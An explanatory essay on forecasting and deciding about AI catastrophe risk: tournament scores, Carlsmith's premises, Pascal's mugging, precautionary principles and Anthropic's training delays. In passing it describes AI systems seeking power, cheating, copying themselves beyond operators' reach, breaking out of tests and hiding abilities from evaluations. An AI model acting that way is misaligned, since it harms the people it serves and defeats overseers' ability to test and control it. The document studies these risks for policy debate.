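By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

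| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that counts the same surprise four times, since the results mostly reflect language models improving faster than expected. The fair ratio is much closer to 3 to 1.

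Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Simply extending each current trend predicted the results at least as well as the typical participant did.

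The organisers had hoped that the short-range scores would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted roughly this result a year earlier. However, with only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the test could have detected only a strong link.

The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI still matters, because they were calm partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive this century. When the organisers asked them to assume that it would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. So someone who trusts the superforecasters about everything except speed should estimate the risk at closer to 1% than to 0.38%, though 1% is still only a third of the experts' figure.

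### The panel of 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel several times a year. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced it, the panel has 339 selected experts as well as superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Narayanan is one of the paper's authors. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because he and Kapoor think forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects is worthwhile.

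Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panellists answered for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were:

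| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reader who thinks the two futures equally likely, and ignores everything in between, should give 6% for 2100.

None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. A catastrophe that only just met the definition would kill more than 800 million people and leave over seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size at 2.13% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, less than a fifth as high. If the panel's experts saw the same proportion, their 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2%, but nobody asked them about extinction. The question also left out a permanent AI takeover that kills few people, which would be an existential catastrophe too.

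The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public gave it 35%. So the superforecasters, the calmer group about extinction in 2022, are not calm about AI in general.

People don't even agree on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if things carry on as they are. But in that study, financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to make an outcome catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that.

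### What changes when the question changes

In the survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 American college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at a median of 5%. The organisers then went back to the same pool of people, gave them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

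The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of unsure people to stay near the first number that comes to mind. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. The graduates evidently had no estimate in mind before they were asked. The follow-up covered only the public, so it can't show how far experts would have moved. Someone who has thought about the subject for years would probably move much less, but even a tenfold shift would erase the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

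Modesty can also make an estimate too high. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. An answer of 5% is a strong claim about a rare event, even though it feels like saying "I don't know."

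Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 people who had accepted invitations to the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Few people attend such a summit unless they already think the danger is serious, so their median mostly reflects who was surveyed.

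Readers can misinterpret the answers of even a well-chosen panel. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why that percentage can differ from the chance of rapid progress.

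Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% if it doesn't. Her best guess for the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" is therefore 33% (20% of 85 plus 80% of 20). Anyone who reads that 33% as her probability of rapid progress overstates it by 13 points. At least one superforecaster admitted he had misread the question, so some panellists probably did give probabilities, and no one can now tell which answers those are.

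The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, saying that the answers can be scored in 2030 and that it trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 and that the other findings stood, but it was the question most readers cared about. The 2026 estimates of catastrophe avoid the problem by assuming slow or rapid progress, which leaves readers to judge how likely each is.

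### Multiplying the premises

Joe Carlsmith tried to make the guesswork easier to inspect in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the danger into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate probabilities for the same premises.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
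|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation at a high level | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power than to build attractive ones that have it | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
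| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's column multiplies to

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 5\%$$

When he used the lowest and highest values he considered reasonable, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, but the six answers in their column multiply to only 0.2%, because a group's typical answers to six questions need not multiply to its typical answer for all six together. Since the way the answers are combined can change the total fivefold, the total deserves little trust. The individual answers are more useful. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment, but they expected people to stop the trouble before it spread. Evidence on how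 well companies and governments contain misbehaving systems should therefore interest both sides.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can badly underestimate a risk if the premises are linked. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He imagined six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages was probably stronger than he looked, and so has a better than even chance at the later ones. Silver later acknowledged the mistake.

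An invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose an argument has six premises, each with either a 20% or an 80% chance of being true, and nobody can tell which, so each looks 50% likely. If the six uncertainties are independent, the chance that all six premises are true is 1.6%. Now suppose a single unknown fact, such as how readily trained systems develop goals of their own, makes all six premises 80% likely or all six 20% likely, with equal odds. In the first case, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%, and in the second it is almost zero. The average is 13%, about eight times as high as before, although each premise still looks 50% likely.

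Carlsmith defined each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, so a perfect reasoner using his method would avoid this error. But a person has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage, then judge whether people would regain control. It is hard to do that without carrying over today's confidence that they would.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates draws a more reassuring lesson from the same kind of uncertainty. Bates gave each premise a range instead of a single value, and calculated that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The invented case shows how this can happen. When the six uncertainties are unrelated, the average is 1.6%, but the most common combination, with three premises at 80% and three at 20%, gives only 0.4%. A few combinations with a much higher risk pull the average up. Bates is right that an average hides this,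 but someone who must decide without knowing which case is real should still use the average, since the high-risk combinations are possible too.

The method also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith left out cases in which people use AI to do harm, and those in which a badly aligned system does not seek power. Five independent routes with a 3% chance each would together give a 14% chance of catastrophe. A pessimist could also reverse the method by listing six things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance of survival is only 26%. The number of steps in an argument therefore affects the total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which follows Carlsmith's argument, treats as a separate claim the idea that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are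 in training. To check whether the number of premises had affected his estimate, Carlsmith reduced his six to three and again got about 5%. He thought the check did little to remove bias, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

When an estimate is very small, most of the real risk can come from the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, as the formula from Ord and colleagues showed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then one in a trillion, which is still tiny but 10<sup>28</sup>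 times his figure.

Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how often careful arguments fail. One estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error must be higher. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly (where the designers of Castle Bravo went wrong), and whether the calculations are correct.

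Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He is 95% sure of the theory, 90% sure that he has applied it properly, and 99% sure of his arithmetic. Multiplying these gives an 85% chance that the argument is sound and a 15% chance that it is flawed. If the risk would be 1% in that case, his estimate should be

$$0.85\times0.000001+0.15\times0.01\approx0.15\%$$

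or about 1 in 650. To get lower, he needs another argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If it is equally good and fully independent, the chance that both are flawed is about 2%, and the estimate falls to roughly 1 in 4,000. LeCun's argument that machines have no evolved drives and RAND's finding that killing everyone is physically difficult are largely independent in this way. Two arguments that both assume AI will improve slowly are not, and the tournament scores are a reason to worry about that assumption in particular.

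Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall, so nearly any mistake means that the real risk is higher, just as nearly any mistake in an estimate of 99% means that it is lower. An estimate of 10% can move either way, so the correction matters much more to Yampolskiy and the most confident sceptics than to Hubinger.

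The 1% in the sceptic's sum also needs a source. It is the risk he would assume if he had no good argument, and it does not come from a calculation. Applying the same formula correctly, someone who starts out like the concerned group in the eight-week debate might put in 20% and get 3%, while someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is fantasy might put in 0.01% and get about 1 in 60,000.

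## Deciding before the evidence is in

Even after allowing for mistakes in his own reasoning, a sceptic could put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% or at 1 in 60,000, depending on his starting point. Legislators can't wait for agreement on a figure, because companies keep training new systems. But legislators can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a particular measure, which is often easier.

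### How much proof to ask for

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) compared checking that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below the lethal dose with checking a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles for defects. He argued that the drug inspector should demand far more certainty, because a mistake could kill people. How sure anyone needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be", so no one can tell from the evidence alone whether there is enough of it.

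Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed danger costs *M*. Acting on a warning is then the better bet whenever the probability of danger is above

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If shipping bad buckles is about as bad as scrapping good ones, an inspector should scrap a batch when a defect is more than 50% likely. If shipping a poisonous batch of a drug is 99 times as bad as wasting a good one, the inspector should scrap the batch when it is more than 1% likely to be poisonous.

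New evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would take the median sceptic in the eight-week debate from 0.12% to 1%, but reaching 50% would take a ratio of about 830. A sceptic who wants proof that AI will kill everyone before he supports any rule is using the standard of evidence that suits belt buckles, though the stakes are more like those of the drug. But some measures would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out not to exist. A worldwide halt has a much larger *F* than a duty to report incidents, so people who are concerned need much better evidence to justify a halt.

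The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, because the side that bears it loses. Drug companies have to show regulators that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. If AI companies had to show that a system far more capable than people would be safe, they could not train one today, since Hubinger says there is no plan for aligning it. If critics instead had to show that it would be dangerous, nobody could stop a company from training it. Moving the burden therefore decides the policy even when no one has learned anything new. Rudner sets the burden separately for each measure, according to how bad each kind of mistake would be.

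Rudner considered the objection that scientists should only report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that it is 2%, which again requires judging how much checking is enough. He was right, but a forecaster who publishes 2% still leaves more of the decision to elected politicians than one who announces that AI is safe. Rudner also wondered how improbable the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted a runaway chain reaction to be before they tested the bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

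### When a precaution pays

Price's rule for safety measures compared their cost with the loss they might prevent. For AI, the largest cost may be benefits that arrive late. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. With those benefits included, a precaution pays when

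$$\Delta p\times L>C+B$$

where Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss, *C* is the direct cost and *B* is the value of what people go without.

Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths. Delaying it by a year would then mean 10 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should accept the delay if the extra year of safety work would remove more than an eightieth of the risk. The median sceptic, who puts it at 0.12%, should refuse the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. But if AI would prevent only 100,000 deaths a year, the threshold falls to 1 in 80,000, and the median sceptic should accept the delay if it would remove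 more than about a hundredth of the risk.

The calculation counts every death equally, although a cure may give an old person ten more years while extinction would take decades from a child. Counting years of life instead would lower the acceptable risk of extinction further.

Δ*p* also has to be the net change. Suppose a halt by one careful company would remove 0.5 points of risk, but there is a one-in-four chance that a reckless rival would take the lead and add 3 points. The rival adds 0.75 points on average, so the halt raises the risk overall. Many arguments against slowing down depend on a probability like that one-in-four, usually with China as the rival.

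ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American companies' products and methods. If the American companies slow down, the Chinese ones lose some of that help. The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes a delay of a few months look less dangerous than its opponents fear, but it offers little reassurance about a halt that lasts for years.

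### Tiny chances of enormous losses

That calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive now. The philosopher Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses an estimate that ten quadrillion more people could live on Earth if humanity survives. If those people count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is enough to justify the year's delay, though nobody could ever tell whether the delay had that effect. An opponent could just as easily claim that AI might help stop an asteroid, so hurrying lowers the chance of extinction by two in a billion. With stakes that large, each new far-fetched claim can change which policy comes out ahead under the rule.

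Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to use magic to repay him the next day. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average that is worth 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

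Philosophers have proposed several ways to let Pascal keep his money, and each has a price:

- He could treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends. But small risks add up. If a company ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 and runs 1,000 experiments that each carry a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is almost 5%.
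- He could hold that value levels off, so that no promise is worth more than some maximum. Past that point, saving another billion people would count for almost nothing.
- He could apply a "leverage penalty", which the economist Robin Hanson suggested. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a quadrillion others, so the more lives a story puts in Pascal's hands, the less he should believe it. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's objection that this may penalise claims that are probable enough to deserve attention. Someone who leads a safety team at a leading AI company, for example, has ordinary evidence that her decisions affect a great many people.

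Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a case that makes it hard to avoid one of these drawbacks. A devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. It is a good offer. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the odds, then a thousand, and each offer looks as good as the last. After accepting 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of surviving the night.

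Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, proved that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unwelcome implications. It must either sometimes recommend giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous, permit refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

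The paradox matters less for AI than critics of the warnings suggest. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay that attacks the mugger's reasoning, objects that people now use his name for any argument about a small chance of a huge loss. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such risks with voting. Suppose a voter has one chance in 10 million of deciding an election that matters $100 to each of 300 million people. Her vote is worth an average of $3,000 to them combined, and few would say she has been mugged. Unlike people who hand their wallets to muggers claiming magical powers, millions of voters who reason as she does will change the result, because votes do decide elections.

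By that standard, neither Hubinger's 10% nor the sceptics' 0.12% is nearly as small as the mugger's odds. But an argument that works only if one counts ten quadrillion future people, or that depends on lowering the risk by one in a billion, is close to Pascal's mugging. Anyone who proposes a costly precaution against AI should be able to justify it by counting only people alive today.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

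People who distrust such calculations often turn to a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Governments adopted a mild version at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, but they still have to decide which measures are cost-effective. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

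The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the principle, like this one, forbid everything, because every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. Banning a new medicine, for example, may lead to deaths it would have prevented. He thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Amodei's account of AI fits this objection. He worries that building AI too fast would be reckless, and that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it. A rule against every serious unproven threat would therefore forbid both building AI and not building it.

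Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes, and other writers have tried to say when such a rule applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by gambling, and face unacceptable outcomes if the gamble fails. The threat must also be realistic.

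AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the probabilities are unreliable. They were arguing against restrictions, but their argument also implies that Gardiner's first condition is met. People do care about the gains, however. Someone with an untreatable cancer has a great deal to lose from caution, so the rule fits a short delay, which only postpones most of the benefits, much better than a permanent ban. Vermeer, Marcus and Christiano are still arguing about whether the threat is realistic. A ban's worst outcome might also be extinction, if a secret project built a dangerous system anyway. In that case, comparing worst outcomes wouldn't favour either option.

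The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with Sunstein's objection directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. On his account, a precaution must pass the test that people use to justify it. If a plausible mechanism is enough to justify acting against a threat, then nobody may choose a precaution that could cause an equally serious threat by an equally plausible mechanism. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the least costly. Proposals about AI do not all fare the same under Steel's test:

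| Precaution | Plausible route from the precaution to a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and compulsory incident reports | None of comparable size, though they might leak secrets |
| A long halt by one country | A less careful country takes the lead |
| A worldwide halt with inspections | Secret projects, or a conflict over enforcement |

Russell and Christiano describe a mechanism, and AI systems have already shown parts of it, so the threat probably qualifies. Evaluators and incident reports pass easily. A long national halt looks doubtful unless other countries join. Whether a worldwide halt passes depends on how well inspections would work, and nobody has tried such inspections.

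### Effects nobody foresees

Merton's causes of unplanned consequences apply to precautions as much as to technologies, and the unknown harms and benefits may not cancel out. Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that even his choice of grocery shop might affect human survival, and Pascal replies that the possible harms and benefits cancel out. The mugger answers that they would have to be exactly equal, because the smallest difference is enough to break the tie.

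To cancel out, unforeseen benefits and harms would also have to last equally long. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of an unforeseen benefit worth $10 billion a year, and a 10% chance of an unforeseen harm that costs as much. If both would last 20 years, the average benefit and the average harm are each $20 billion, so they cancel. If people can withdraw the system after one bad year, the average harm drops to $1 billion, and the unforeseen effects alone make the system worth trying. If the harm can't be reversed and lasts all 20 years, but the benefit lasts only one, the system loses $19 billion on average.

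People have been able to stop using most technologies. They gave up CFCs and leaded petrol once they understood the damage, and they live much longer than people did in 1800. This record is a good reason to welcome AI experiments that people can undo, such as trying a scheduling assistant in an office. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system that has copied itself beyond its operators' reach, or to a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) have been available for anyone to download.

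Pascal can also reply that he has no idea which shop is safer, so the mugger's tiny difference gives him nothing to act on. But people do have some idea about AI, because they have reasons to expect that it will bring cures and that systems trained to succeed by any means will cheat.

### What waiting can buy

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. People who preserve a valley this year can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn something in the meantime, preserving the valley has extra value because they can use what they learn. Comparing the average costs and benefits of building now leaves out this value.

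The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can never take back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that publishing is safe and brings $100 billion in benefits, and a 20% chance that it does $300 billion of damage. On average, publishing now gains $20 billion, so a simple comparison favours it. The company could instead test the model for a year, which would cut the benefits to $90 billion.

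| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $20 billion |
| Wait a year, and tests reveal any danger | $72 billion |
| Wait a year, and tests catch half of the dangers | $42 billion |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | $12 billion |

Waiting beats publishing at once if the tests would catch a dangerous model more than about 13% of the time, assuming they never flag a safe one as dangerous. If they would catch nothing, waiting wastes $8 billion. If a company keeps the model on its own computers and could withdraw it after the first $10 billion of damage, releasing it now would bring $78 billion on average, more than releasing it after a year of perfect tests. The case for delay is therefore strong only for steps that can't be reversed.

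People worried about AI want companies to wait for evidence before building, while many sceptics want governments to wait for evidence before regulating. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that regulators should wait. It accepted that alignment is unsolved, but said there was "plenty of time" because there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI's help. Putting other problems first was reasonable in July 2025, but time ran out much faster than the essay implied. Anyone who recommends waiting should say what evidence would end the wait, and whether it would leave enough time to act.

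In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described why waiting for evidence often doesn't work. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When there were few cars, people didn't foresee what cars would do to cities. By the time they understood, they had built suburbs they could reach only by car.

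AI companies have quickly become harder to slow down, even as evidence of the risks has grown. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, researchers could have said little about how an AI agent might break out of a test. By December 2026 they had dozens of documented cases to study, but a slowdown would have affected more than a billion users, and investors had just bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record.

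Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping the alternatives alive. Employees of AI companies asked for something similar when they wrote to the US government in July 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted support for an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted on Manton Reece's blog, 2026).

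Their request is much less demanding than a halt, but the tools would be useful only if they were ready before the need for them was obvious. Ways of checking another country's data centres, for example, might take years to develop. A sceptic could therefore support the request without believing the warnings, as a homeowner buys a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire. The sceptic's best objection is that governments tend to use powers once they have them.

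### Making rules on thin evidence

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report named the problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, their measures may be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for firm evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities may leave no time to protect people. These are Rudner's two kinds of mistake, with the added difficulty that the evidence may arrive all at once.

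Opponents of regulation have usually stressed the drawbacks of acting early. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on the largest AI models, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, of Andreessen's investment firm, argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

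Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think such demands can keep the evidence from ever appearing. They set remarks about AI beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

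The comparison is unfair in one respect. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI. Similar wording also shows little about whether someone is right, since someone who truthfully says that evidence is lacking will use much the same words.

The paper's distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how they do it, and often just require them to record and disclose things, as food makers do on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce evidence. Without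 them, companies have a reason not to look for problems. The paper quotes legal advice that warns firms against putting a possible fault in writing, since a lawyer may one day show it to a jury.

They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and recording how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a national AI institute. They call the downside of requiring some companies to do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is probably true for the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, but less obviously so for small firms if lawmakers set the size threshold too low.

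Many of their opponents could agree. In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. Registering a model isn't highly committal. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. That is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't answer the article's argument.

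### Promises that depend on tests

Companies have tried to avoid the dilemma by promising to take certain steps if tests give certain results, so that they agree on the response before anyone knows whom the evidence will embarrass. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an early case. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company's policy sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model might describe such weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could give substantial help to someone with basic technical knowledge. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the code better and block dangerous answers. If it could not yet do so, it had to weaken the model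 or postpone the release until it could.

Amodei held the launch back while the team tested the model for almost a week. The team found that the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", because competitors were about to launch and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. Since the results favored release, we can't tell from this episode what the company would have done if the model had been as capable as the team feared.

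Such promises can fail if a model hides an ability from the tests or a company rewrites its thresholds. In November 2026 Amodei proposed writing the idea into law, so that regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He didn't say what the thresholds should be, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted, and would leave them to a qualified agency.

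Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), agrees that the government should have this power. But he expects disputes over individual models because the science of measuring these risks is immature. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't depend on anyone detecting danger, but it would slow research even if there were no danger.

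Narayanan and Kapoor would rely much less on thresholds and caps. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and resilience (the ability to absorb harm and recover) their general approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience has a very small *F* in Rudner's terms. A hospital that prepares to keep working when its computers fail has spent its money well even if no rogue AI ever attacks it, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too.

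Resilience does much less about *M*. People can prepare for a cyberattack, a pandemic or a wave of fraud and recover afterwards, but they can't recover from a disaster that leaves nobody able to repair the damage. Resilience is therefore a good first response for people on either side, but it is enough only for those who are confident that people will always be able to recover. Others also need measures that make an unrecoverable disaster less likely.

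### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes these actions as first steps towards the law he wants, under which every leading company would wait 60 to 90 days.

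The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues during the delay and most of the progress carries on without the new model. The forecasters think this figure is slightly too low. They expect the waiting periods to have a larger effect, since these would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A 14-day wait kept in place throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months.

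Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their work is therefore not independent support for the group's forecasts. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two. By this estimate, even his proposed law would provide about a third of a year.

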